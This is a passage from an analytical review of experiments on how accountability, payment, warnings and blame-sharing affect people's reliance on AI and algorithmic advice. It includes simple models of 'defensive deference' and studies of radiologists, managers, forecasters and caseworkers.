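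Accountable students gave away about 50% more staff than the control group. Their own hospitals treated fewer patients (79.6 against 82.6), while the agent's hospital treated more (57.95 against 53.2). Together, the two hospitals treated 137.55 patients in the accountable group and 135.8 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. León and colleagues also report that accountable students took longer to decide but did not find the work more demanding.

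Wilkins interprets the sharing as a sign that accountable students were more engaged with the system as a whole. They may also have shared because helping a partner is easier to defend in an interview than keeping their own nurses. Although three of the measures differed significantly, they amount to one finding, because a nurse who has gone to the other hospital can't treat patients in this one.

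The experiment did not measure automation bias. The agent gave no advice, so students could not make a commission error by following bad advice. It also didn't monitor for problems, so they could not make an omission error by relying on it to alert them. Sharing more isn't clearly better or worse, since that depends on whether the other hospital is busy. The experiment shows that expecting an interview can change how people treat a machine, but a generous player might be just as likely as a selfish one to accept a machine's wrong advice.

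### Choosing job applicants with a dashboard

Kupfer's experiment did involve advice that could be wrong. Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. The dashboard's first page showed little more than the ratings, so participants had to open the applicants' individual pages to discover the errors.

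In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, one group read about its legal responsibility and expected to be questioned about its reasoning. A second group learned that similar systems had made errors and that checking was therefore essential. The control group read only a description of the dashboard. The researchers recorded how many pages people opened and how many of the five best applicants they chose.

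| | Control | Responsible, expecting questions | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

The participants who expected questions did not check significantly more than the control group, and they chose no better. The warning worked somewhat better, in that warned participants opened significantly more of the detailed pages for the first job and more of the applicants' personality interviews for the second. They also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, although they chose no better. For the first job, they spent about half as long as the control group on the applicants' overview pages (121 seconds against 234), so they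 may not have checked for longer even though they opened more pages.

The number of correct choices is a fairly good measure of how well participants distinguished the right applicants from the overrated ones. Everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, so nobody could do well just by rejecting more of those the dashboard rated highly. They also had to choose the right people instead. Neither instruction made participants significantly better at this.

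There was not much room for improvement, though. Someone who took the five highest-rated applicants would probably have got three or four right, and even the control group averaged more than four. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect on checking. For the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the responsible group and the control group ran from 3.9 fewer detailed pages to 8.2 more, and 8.2 more would be almost double the control group's number.

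To explain the disappointing result, Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people performed better when they were accountable for their decision process, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. That explanation doesn't fit the study's instructions, which told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. Their other explanation, that everyone in a laboratory expects some kind of evaluation, is more convincing. The announcement was also mild, and many students could have thought it meant an ordinary questionnaire.

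In the student flight simulator, the accountable participants were also warned that the aid made mistakes. Kupfer's responsible participants learned that they had a duty to verify the dashboard's ratings, but not that any of the ratings were likely to be wrong, and no group received both messages. Perhaps people who expect to be questioned about their decisions look for errors only if they have some reason to think there are any.

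*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment on such warnings. One group learned how often an AI system was wrong, another learned how often it was right, and a third learned neither. The researchers concluded that warnings make people less likely to acquire the AI's biases. Varying both the warning and whether participants are told to expect an interview would be a simple way to find out whether accountability reduces errors only when people are also warned.

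### Paying people for correct answers

Some researchers suspect that participants follow wrong advice because they have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found weaker evidence or none. Experts also know more than online workers, so knowledge rather than motivation could explain the difference. Experimenters can vary motivation directly by paying for correct answers.

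Paying people more for correct answers resembles outcome accountability in that it gives them a reason to check the advice, but they don't have to explain their answers to anyone or worry about what that person thinks of computers.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer a question or admit they did not know. The AI's advice was usually wrong, yet access to it almost stopped people from admitting ignorance. When they earned nothing for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Paying for accuracy made people seek the advice less often, override it more and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without the AI.

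The researchers compare this improvement with the one that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick obtained by making people accountable. The two results are similar, but because the advice was usually wrong, relying on it less would tend to make anyone more accurate. The gain therefore doesn't show that payment helped people tell right advice from wrong. They also didn't record whether people checked the advice elsewhere, so greater vigilance may not be the explanation.

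Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary payment encourages overreliance even among people who are perfectly rational. Someone who accepts an AI's answer saves the effort of working it out. If P<sub>AI</sub> is the chance that the AI is right, P<sub>H</sub> the chance that the person would be right alone, λ the cost of the person's effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one, the person should accept the AI's answer whenever

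P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β).

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of thinking is worth 1 penny to the person. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. A person who would be right 80% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65% of the time, because accepting earns 3.9 pence on average, while thinking earns 4.8 pence, or 3.8 after subtracting the penny for effort.

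Larger rewards and penalties shrink this bias but never remove it as long as thinking takes effort. Holstein and colleagues therefore propose a bonus for people who work out the correct answer themselves. In the example, a bonus of 1.25 pence would exactly cancel the advantage of accepting the AI's answer.

The same reasoning can apply to accountability. Having to answer for a mistake works like a larger penalty, so it should make checking more worthwhile, but the effect should be smallest where checking takes a lot of effort. When an evaluator asks how a person checked, the effect is closer to that of the bonus, because the person gets some credit for the effort itself.

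Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. They could accept the answer immediately or choose a category themselves on another screen, which did not show the AI's answer. The three groups of 60 participants had different payment rules but the same maximum earnings of £1.80.

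| Payment rule | Any correct answer | Bonus for choosing the correct category oneself | AI's answer accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. The targeted bonus was meant to direct their effort to the photographs where they could do better than the AI, but acceptance fell by only 9 percentage points on those photographs (from 22% to 13%), compared with 21 points where the AI was better than people (from 73% to 52%). Judged by which answers they accepted, people became worse at telling when to rely on the AI.

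With the targeted bonus, people's final answers were more often correct, both on photographs where humans usually did better (57.3% against 49.9%) and on those where the AI did (87.1% against 81.4%). They got more of the second group right despite using the AI less on them, partly because they could decline its answer, which counted as not relying on it, and then choose the same category themselves. Participants admitted doing this for the money, and it was most common with the fixed bonus.

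The reported improvement in accuracy may also be due to chance. Overall, the targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size normally gives a t statistic of about 0.5, when about 2 is needed for significance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, apparently because of how they weighted participants in the analysis. Even the larger gain on photographs where humans usually did better, 0.25 standard deviations, would not be significant on an ordinary test. The fall in acceptance is much larger and would easily be significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bonus makes people accept less advice, but only weak evidence that it helps them tell which advice to accept.

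People who received the targeted bonus also completed fewer photographs in the time available, averaging 23.6 compared with 25.4 under the ordinary rule, and found the task more mentally demanding.

### Holding the AI responsible

Other researchers have measured how responsible people feel when they work with AI, without making anyone accountable. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw an explanation of which features had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

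Participants' first answers let the researchers identify the mistakes that the AI caused. On average, participants changed 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones, so following the AI did slightly more harm than good.

After the last car, participants rated how responsible they thought the AI was for the outcome. Those who held it more responsible had abandoned more right answers for its wrong ones (correlation 0.32). They had also corrected slightly more of their own mistakes with its help (correlation 0.19), but this link was no longer significant after controlling for how competent and transparent they thought the AI was. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI and so lead people to accept wrong advice.

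The study is much weaker evidence for this than an experiment on accountability would be, because participants rated the AI's responsibility only at the end. Their earlier behavior may explain their ratings, as with the questionnaires after the simulated flights. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer several times could reasonably say that the AI was responsible for the result.

The researchers did assign the explanations at random, but seeing them had little effect on responsibility or errors. It correlated only 0.10 with holding the AI responsible and 0.11 with abandoning right answers, and correlations this small could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The study also can't show that people who hold an AI responsible are worse at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. They followed more of its wrong advice, but they also tended to follow more of its right advice, and the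 correlations for wrong and right advice are not clearly different.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people imagined approving loans together with either an AI system or a human colleague. When things went wrong, those who had imagined working with the AI held themselves more responsible than those who had imagined a human colleague. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore be weaker with a machine than with a person who can take some of the blame, although people checking real loans may respond differently.

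What an organisation calls its AI could also affect how many errors people catch. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group had 1,200 human resources and finance managers review identical documents, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. Some managers read that an "AI employee" had written the documents, and others read that an AI tool had. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI on the organisation chart, the "employee" label reduced the number of errors they caught by 16% and increased their requests for further review by 44%. These managers also assigned more of the accountability to the AI and less to themselves.

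One of the researchers, Kropp, told Fortune (2026) that employees working with humanlike AI were essentially becoming lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to it. That claim goes beyond what the experiment showed. Fewer than one in four of the managers worked in organisations that listed AI on their organisation charts, and the rest showed little sign of any effect. The researchers also changed only the label, not what managers had to answer for. The managers who caught fewer errors asked for more review, so they may have been leaving the checking to someone else rather than trusting the drafts.

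### When other people can see how someone uses AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have told randomly chosen users of a language model that they would have to justify the model's output. Some experimenters have instead let other people see how participants used AI, which can make participants feel accountable even without being told that they are.

In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people wrote programs with an AI assistant, either alone or with a partner. The AI wrote an estimated 23.1% of the final code for people working alone, 1.4% for pairs who shared one assistant, and 1.2% for pairs in which each partner had their own. Participants said that having a partner made them more careful with the AI's output, especially when both could see the prompts and replies.

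These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 66.5% for people working alone and from 0.2% to 9.5% for pairs sharing an assistant. Pairs might also use less of the AI's code even if neither partner felt accountable, because two people can solve problems for each other that one would have taken to the AI. One pair still took 56% of its code from the AI, and its members hardly talked to each other. The researchers thought this silence had weakened the sense of accountability, but it could equally mean that the partners had not helped each other much.

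The share of AI-written code also doesn't measure how well the pairs told good code from bad, so their lower reliance on the AI is not evidence that they did this better. If the AI's code was good, they may have wasted time replacing it, and if it was bad, they could have improved their program by rejecting nearly all of it without examining any.

Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* also measured performance, in a field experiment with 450 American freelancers. They sorted images into categories using AI recommendations, and knew that a human resources specialist would evaluate them and that the best could win a contract extension with higher pay. The evaluator saw only accuracy for some workers, but for the others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

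Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible followed fewer of its recommendations and performed worse. They apparently worried that accepting its help would make them look less capable. They relied on the AI less but did not get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If they had mainly rejected wrong recommendations, their performance should have risen.

Unlike most laboratory participants, both groups of workers had something to lose, because the evaluator could affect whether they got more work. The experiment comes close to comparing outcome accountability with process accountability, but the evaluator saw how often workers had deferred to the AI, not whether they had good reasons for doing so. The evaluator therefore couldn't distinguish a worker who had compared the image with the recommendation and rightly changed an answer from one who had changed it without thinking.

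Almog's result suggests that monitoring how often staff accept an AI's advice, as a way to get them to check it, could backfire where the advice is good. A fairer measure would separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so that workers also got credit for accepting good advice.

### A trial of who answers for the AI's errors

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial that does vary accountability for an AI's mistakes. The researchers, from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, ask participants to forecast demand for products from two pieces of numerical information. One group has no AI tool. The other four have one, and differ in what they read about its reliability and about whether responsibility for its errors lies with the participant or with an outside analytics team that monitors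 and corrects the AI.

The researchers plan to recruit about 400 people for this experiment and another 400 for a second. Their registration lists the trial as ongoing until December 2027 and contains no results. The researchers state there that they specified their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The dates leave some doubt about this, because they registered the trial on 30 March 2026 but list October 2025 as the start of the trial and 10 January 2026 as the start of the intervention.

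The main outcome is weight on advice, which measures how far people move from their first forecast towards the AI's:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI's forecast − first forecast).

If someone first predicts sales of 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 140 and changes their prediction to 130, they have moved 30 of the 40 units between the two forecasts, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's forecast, and 1 means adopting it.

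This measures how much people rely on the AI, but not how well they discriminate between its good and bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers study reliance on AI, treats that discrimination as essential to appropriate reliance. Of two people with an average weight of 0.5, one might move halfway towards every forecast, while the other might adopt the good ones and ignore the bad. Dharanikota and Ilango will also measure how accurate the final forecasts are, which helps. Comparing the weight people give to the AI's good forecasts with the weight they give to its bad ones would help more.

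The accountability manipulation combines responsibility with oversight, because the analytics team that is responsible for the AI's errors also monitors and corrects the AI. If participants rely more on the tool when the team is responsible, they may be less careful because someone else will take the blame, but they may also reasonably expect a tool monitored by experts to make fewer mistakes. The second experiment should make these explanations easier to separate, because it independently varies who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI's output.

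## When following the aid is the safer choice

A person who checks an aid's advice and decides that it is probably wrong may still follow it. If the advice is wrong, the person can point to the aid, whereas someone who overrides good advice has to explain the mistake alone. Defensive deference is following an aid because one expects less blame for a mistake made by following it than for one made by overriding it. It differs from the failures of vigilance in the flight simulators because the person has looked at the evidence and may have read it correctly. Accountability could make this problem worse by giving people a reason to want an excuse.

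### How sharing the blame changes the decision

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a mistake normally brings a person a penalty of L, in blame, lost pay or anything else they want to avoid. If they follow wrong advice, a share s of the blame moves to the aid. If they override right advice, the blame grows by a proportion k.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
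|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | 0 | L(1 − s) |
| Person overrides it | L(1 + k) | 0 |

If p is the chance that the advice is wrong, following it costs pL(1 − s) on average and overriding it costs (1 − p)L(1 + k). Overriding is cheaper only if

p > (1 + k) / (2 + k − s).

When s and k are both zero, the threshold is 0.50, so the person overrides any advice that is more likely wrong than right. With s = 0.3 and k = 0.5, the threshold rises to 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. A person who thinks the advice is 60% likely to be wrong will follow it, because the average loss is 0.42L for following and 0.60L for overriding. In 100 such decisions, the person would make about 60 mistakes by following the advice, compared with 40 by overriding it.

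The threshold does not depend on L. Doubling the penalty for every mistake doubles the expected penalty both for following the advice and for overriding it, so the person still follows advice that is 60% likely to be wrong.

A larger L does make checking more worthwhile. Suppose the person initially thinks the advice has a 10% chance of being wrong. The expected loss from following it unchecked is 0.07L, so a check that would show for certain whether the advice is right is worth up to 0.07L of effort. If L is equivalent to 100 minutes of work, it is worth spending up to 7 minutes on the check, and if L doubles, up to 14. Without shared blame, these figures would be 10 and 20 minutes. Being able to blame the aid therefore also discourages people from checking it.

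When a check is conclusive, p is close to 0 or 1, so the threshold hardly matters. Students in the flight simulator could read a gauge that was never wrong, so they had little opportunity for defensive deference. But a radiologist who rechecks a faint shadow may still think it is 60% likely to be harmless, and in such cases how blame is divided can determine what happens to the patient.

An employer can therefore hold people accountable in ways that have opposite effects. A manager who asks for an explanation only when staff override the aid raises k. Asking staff who followed the aid what else they looked at lowers s, because they can no longer use "the computer recommended it" as an excuse. The value of s can even be negative, if people are more embarrassed by a mistake they copied than by one of their own. Almog's freelancers, who worried that accepting an AI's help would make them look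 less capable, may have been in this position. With s = −0.5 and k = 0, the threshold is 0.40, and people reject some advice they think is probably right.

### Recommendations that change preferences

Economists usually treat advice as information that changes what people believe, and people then choose whatever seems best. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose that a recommendation also changes how much people mind each kind of mistake.

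In their model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky option after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The person also has some information that the algorithm lacks. Choosing the safe option when the risky one would have turned out well costs c<sub>I</sub>, and taking the risk when it turns out badly costs c<sub>II</sub>. A person who made the mistake by going against the recommendation suffers an extra loss, Δ<sub>I</sub> or Δ<sub>II</sub>, which the organisation does not share. The person takes the risk only if the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than

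- c<sub>I</sub> / (c<sub>I</sub> + c<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>) when the algorithm recommends the safe option, or
- (c<sub>I</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>) / (c<sub>I</sub> + c<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>) when it recommends the risky one.

For example, suppose an unnecessary test carries a loss of 1 and a missed disease a loss of 4. A doctor with no fear of contradicting the algorithm should order the test whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. If missing a disease after the algorithm recommended a test adds a further loss of 4 for the doctor, the threshold after such a recommendation falls to 1/9, or about 11%. The doctor now also tests patients whose risk, given the algorithm's information, is between 11% and 20%. When both kinds of mistake carry a loss of L and the extra loss is kL, the threshold is the same as in the simple blame model with s = 0.

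McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when people lose more for wrongly contradicting a recommendation, they follow recommendations more often and the organisation's results never improve. People who follow the algorithm defensively stop using information that it lacks. This does the most damage in difficult cases, because someone who is certain of the answer can safely contradict the algorithm.

In extreme cases, any recommendation is worse than none. For example, a doctor might be right 90% of the time and an aid 70% of the time, with independent errors in yes-or-no decisions. When they disagree, the aid is wrong about 79% of the time, so the doctor should override it. But if wrongly overriding the aid is four times as bad for the doctor as any other mistake (k = 3, s = 0), the doctor will override it only when it is more than 80% likely to be wrong. The doctor will therefore always follow the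 aid, and will be right 70% of the time instead of 90%.

The extra loss from a mistake made against the aid's advice can depend on the kind of mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test against an algorithm's advice may at most annoy an insurer, while one who omits a test the algorithm recommended may face a malpractice suit. A manager who rejects a good job applicant against the algorithm's advice rarely hears about it again. Defensive deference should therefore be strongest when the aid recommends caution.

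The extra loss could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from it. People may treat the recommendation as the normal choice and regard doing worse than it as a loss. If losses count twice as much as gains, k is 1 and the threshold for overriding is 67%, even if nobody else ever learns of the decision. So finding that people follow an aid against their own judgment does not by itself show that they fear blame.

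McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that, apart from the extra loss, the person wants the same thing as the organisation. If their goals differ, some deference could be useful. A doctor who orders too many tests because the clinic earns money from them might make better decisions if contradicting an algorithm were uncomfortable.

They suggest changing the algorithm rather than the people. It could recommend the safe option less often, or withhold its advice when it is unsure, so that people use their own information in borderline cases. This is a mathematical result about how people would behave if they had such preferences, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

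### X-ray readings saved or deleted

Some clinicians worry about contradicting an AI system. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, 3 of 20 interviewees raised the legal implications of not following an AI system's recommendation. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had similar concerns about psychiatry, where a tool might flag a suicide risk that the psychiatrist does not find when talking to the patient.

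The law may be less one-sided than doctors fear. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor does not become liable merely by declining to follow an AI's prediction. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors might be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice, and the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has only just received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. But defensive deference depends on what doctors expect to happen to them, so the fear of a lawsuit will affect their behavior in the same way even if it is mistaken.

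*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists agree with an AI more often when its output stays on record. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

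The radiologists first worked without AI. In the other three sessions, they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image. The labels supposedly came from a different AI program each time, but one of the researchers had chosen them all. They were the same in every session and wrong for 12 of the 90 images. In one session, the experimenter said that the AI's results would be saved, and in another that they would not be. In the last session, the experimenter again said that the results would be saved, and a box marked the suspicious area on images labelled abnormal.

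The table gives the radiologists' errors on the images the AI got wrong. A false positive here is a follow-up scan for a patient without cancer, and a false negative is a failure to follow up a patient with cancer.

| Session | False positives (8 images) | False negatives (4 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI output to be deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI output to be saved | 86.0% | 33.0% |
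| AI output to be saved, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Without the box, the radiologists made more false positives when the output would be saved than when it would be deleted (p = 0.03). They also made more false negatives, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement will be on record, since agreeing seems safer if anyone sues.

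Saving a permanent record of the AI's output had a small effect compared with the AI itself. When the AI's labels were wrong, radiologists' false-positive rate was 29 percentage points higher than without AI, even when they believed the output would be deleted. Saving it added another 5.5 points.

The evidence for even this small effect is fragile. Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five of the six radiologists, because the sixth doubted the cover story and had not noticed whether the output was to be saved. Five radiologists reading eight images each make 40 readings, so 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. The actual count may differ a little, because the percentages come from a statistical model. But if only two or three readings changed, a simple test would give a p-value of at least 0.25 even if all changed in the same direction, so the reported p-value of 0.03 depends heavily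 on the model.

The radiologists also knew that this was research and that no patient would sue them. Real legal risk might have made the effect larger, but a real hospital keeps so many records that one more might make no difference. In every session, the researchers told the radiologists that they would compare their performance with their colleagues', so even those who expected the AI's output to be deleted had some reason to feel accountable.

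Something other than fear of liability could also explain the result. Because each session supposedly used a different program, the radiologists may have assumed that the program whose results went into the patient's file was the better one. In that case, the instruction would have changed their beliefs about the AI rather than their fear of contradicting it. Their confidence ratings don't clearly point to defensive deference either. People who agree with an AI only to protect themselves should feel less sure of their answers, but the radiologists' confidence in their decisions hardly differed between sessions.

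If McLaughlin and Spiess are right about unequal penalties, saving the output should matter most when the AI labels an image abnormal, because a radiologist who dismisses that warning could miss a cancer. Ordering a scan after the AI labels an image normal is much less risky for the radiologist. In the experiment, saving the output raised false negatives by 6.3 points, about as much as it raised false positives, but with so few readings a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

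If a hospital deleted the AI's output because of this result, it would have no way of finding out how often its radiologists followed wrong labels, or whether the software had got worse. Keeping the output on record and adding the box is less drastic, and it reduced false negatives from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), a bigger improvement than deleting the output achieved. But the session with the box always came last, and by then the radiologists had seen the same images three times.

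### Valuing a house for a buyer or a bank

Radiologists may follow an AI to avoid legal trouble. People who have to report a number may use an algorithm's figure because it looks objective. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compared business decisions about what to do, such as whether to sell an asset, with decisions about what to tell outsiders, such as the asset's value. Outsiders often review reported figures, so people making reporting decisions should feel more accountable.

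The researchers asked 410 people online to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value from photographs and the prices of similar houses. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and others had to report its value on an application for a small business loan. After making an estimate, participants received a second one from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, which was always 6% lower than their own. They then gave a final estimate.

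Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate. The table shows the average weight participants gave the algorithm's advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

| Purpose of the estimate | No accuracy rate given | 90% accuracy rate given |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell (operating) | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application (reporting) | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Participants relied on the algorithm much more for the loan application than for the decision to sell when they did not know how accurate it was. Once they knew it was usually accurate, their reliance differed little between the two. One would expect this if people use an algorithm partly for protection and need less protection once they have a better reason to trust it.

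Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted the difference between 0.53 and 0.72, however. They had designed the experiment to show that an accuracy rate below 100% would help an algorithm less than a human when people felt accountable. They found this, but only just. The unpredicted difference is statistically stronger, but another experiment would need to confirm it because they noticed it afterwards.

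The algorithm itself seems to have had some appeal to loan applicants. They may also have moved towards its advice because it was lower than their own estimate, since overstating a house's value to a bank can get someone into trouble. But that reason would apply equally to a lower figure from a human agent, and when no accuracy rate was given, participants did not rely more on the agent for a loan application. They moved 0.58 of the way towards the agent's figure, and the group averages imply that people deciding whether to sell moved about 0.57.

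To find out what that appeal was, Aghazadeh and colleagues asked another 101 people to choose between the algorithm and the agent before reporting a value to a lender. Among people told to give an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to give an accurate one, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Participants thought humans were more prone to bias and algorithms to error. Someone expecting to defend a figure might therefore choose an algorithm even while believing that a human would be more accurate.

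The two situations also barely differed in accountability. Participants rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice to others from 1 to 7. The average was 3.82 for the loan application and 3.44 for the decision to sell, both below the midpoint. No loan officer would actually read what participants submitted. Because the advice was always 6% below the participant's own figure, the experiment measured how much people relied on it but not whether they were right to.

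### Managers with permission to blame the adviser

In an experiment reported in *Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023), some participants could avoid having to explain a mistake by following the advice. The participants, 143 managers from German-speaking countries, played the head of a business unit that makes walking frames. An adviser, described as either a marketing expert or an AI, forecast next year's sales, and the managers could adjust the forecast. The researchers deliberately produced the forecast with a poor method, so the managers had good reason to change it.

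Managers whose final forecast was more than 10% wrong had to justify the error in writing, in at least 200 characters. But some managers learned that they would be excused if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it was. In the simple blame model, this raises s, because a mistake made by following the adviser carries a smaller penalty. The managers also earned more for accurate forecasts, so following bad advice to avoid writing a justification would cost them money.

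| Adviser | Average adjustment, no excuse offered | Average adjustment, excused if they followed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers advised by the marketing expert changed the bad forecast only about half as much when following it gave them an excuse, and their average error was 18.40%, compared with 16.98% without the excuse. The excuse had no such effect on managers advised by the AI, whose average error was 17.0% with or without it.

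Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers share responsibility with human advisers but are reluctant to share it with an AI, because they doubt that their superiors would accept a machine as a scapegoat. If this is right, s is small for AI, and people have less reason to rely on it for protection from blame than to rely on a colleague. Outside observers may distinguish less between the two. In the experiment *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers held an AI adviser only slightly less responsible than a human one for good advice that someone had followed.

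But managers could avoid writing 200 characters by leaving either adviser's forecast unchanged, so doubts about scapegoats should not have mattered to those who only wanted to avoid the writing. Perhaps the managers imagined how their superiors would react and paid little attention to the experiment's rule. The difference between the advisers may also be due to chance (p = 0.059).

The groups may not have been comparable, either. The researchers excluded 82 of the 225 managers for failing questions about the instructions, which left 87 who were not offered the excuse but only 56 who were, perhaps because the additional rule made the instructions harder to follow. If so, the groups offered the excuse contained a larger proportion of careful readers, who might have treated a bad forecast differently even without it.

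### Having to give a reason for disagreeing

Many organisations require staff to record a reason for changing an aid's recommendation but not for accepting it. This adds a cost to every override, whether or not it turns out to be right. If recording the reason costs d, and blame is otherwise equal, a person overrides only when

p > 1/2 + d / (2L).

If a mistake means a loss of 10 and writing the note means a loss of 2, the threshold is 0.60. If a mistake means a loss of 100, the threshold is 0.51. Unlike in the blame model, a larger L helps, because people will not mind writing a short note to avoid a serious mistake. The requirement should therefore distort minor decisions most. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a loss of this kind in a variation on their model and point out that it can lead people to follow advice they know is wrong. In this example, that happens once the loss from writing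 the note is greater than the loss from the mistake.

Such a rule can still improve decisions if people override too much. In the forecasting experiment in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, people who had to record a reason for changing a statistical forecast made better use of the forecasts and were more accurate. Making the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to ask explicitly to change it, also helped. Earlier research had found that forecasters often changed reliable forecasts unnecessarily, so a small obstacle could prevent many bad changes while also preventing a few good ones. *Against your better judgment?*, a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, recommends that managers justify their adjustments in writing.

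The managers in Aschauer and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem, because their adviser's forecast was bad and they needed to change it more. When people have to give reasons only for disagreeing with an aid, they agree with it more, whether its advice is good or bad. This raises accuracy where they reject too much good advice, as in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, and lowers it where they miss the aid's mistakes. It does not in itself make them better at telling good advice from bad.

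Asking people for a reason whether they follow or override the aid would remove this imbalance. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation on some ground other than that the system produced it. In the interviews with 20 health professionals, two thought that better records of the reasons for a decision could protect them legally. A doctor who has written down why a warning seemed mistaken is in a better position than one who ignored it without explanation, so k might fall. But giving a reason every time takes longer, and busy people may soon start pasting the same sentence into every file.

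No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned users of an AI system to explain only their overrides, explain every decision or explain nothing. To detect defensive deference, such an experiment would also need to ask people privately, before their recorded decision, how likely they thought the advice was to be wrong. Someone who privately says 60% and then follows the advice is deferring for some reason other than belief. None of the experiments on saved X-ray readings, house valuations or sales forecasts collected these private estimates.

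### When a prediction removes an excuse

An algorithm can also make people easier to blame. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers at the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The service had introduced an algorithm to predict how long new job seekers would remain unemployed, and hoped caseworkers would give more help to those at risk of long unemployment. Caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of 3,183 job seekers.

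Caseworkers who saw a prediction that a job seeker would be unemployed only briefly were more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month, and these job seekers left unemployment sooner. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected the person to find work quickly.

Arni and Körtner attribute this to how supervisors assign blame. When someone stays unemployed for a year, a supervisor usually cannot tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was difficult. But if an algorithm had predicted three months, the caseworker cannot easily blame the circumstances. Caseworkers therefore concentrate on people who were predicted to find work quickly but might not, and they risk less blame for cases that everyone expects to go badly.

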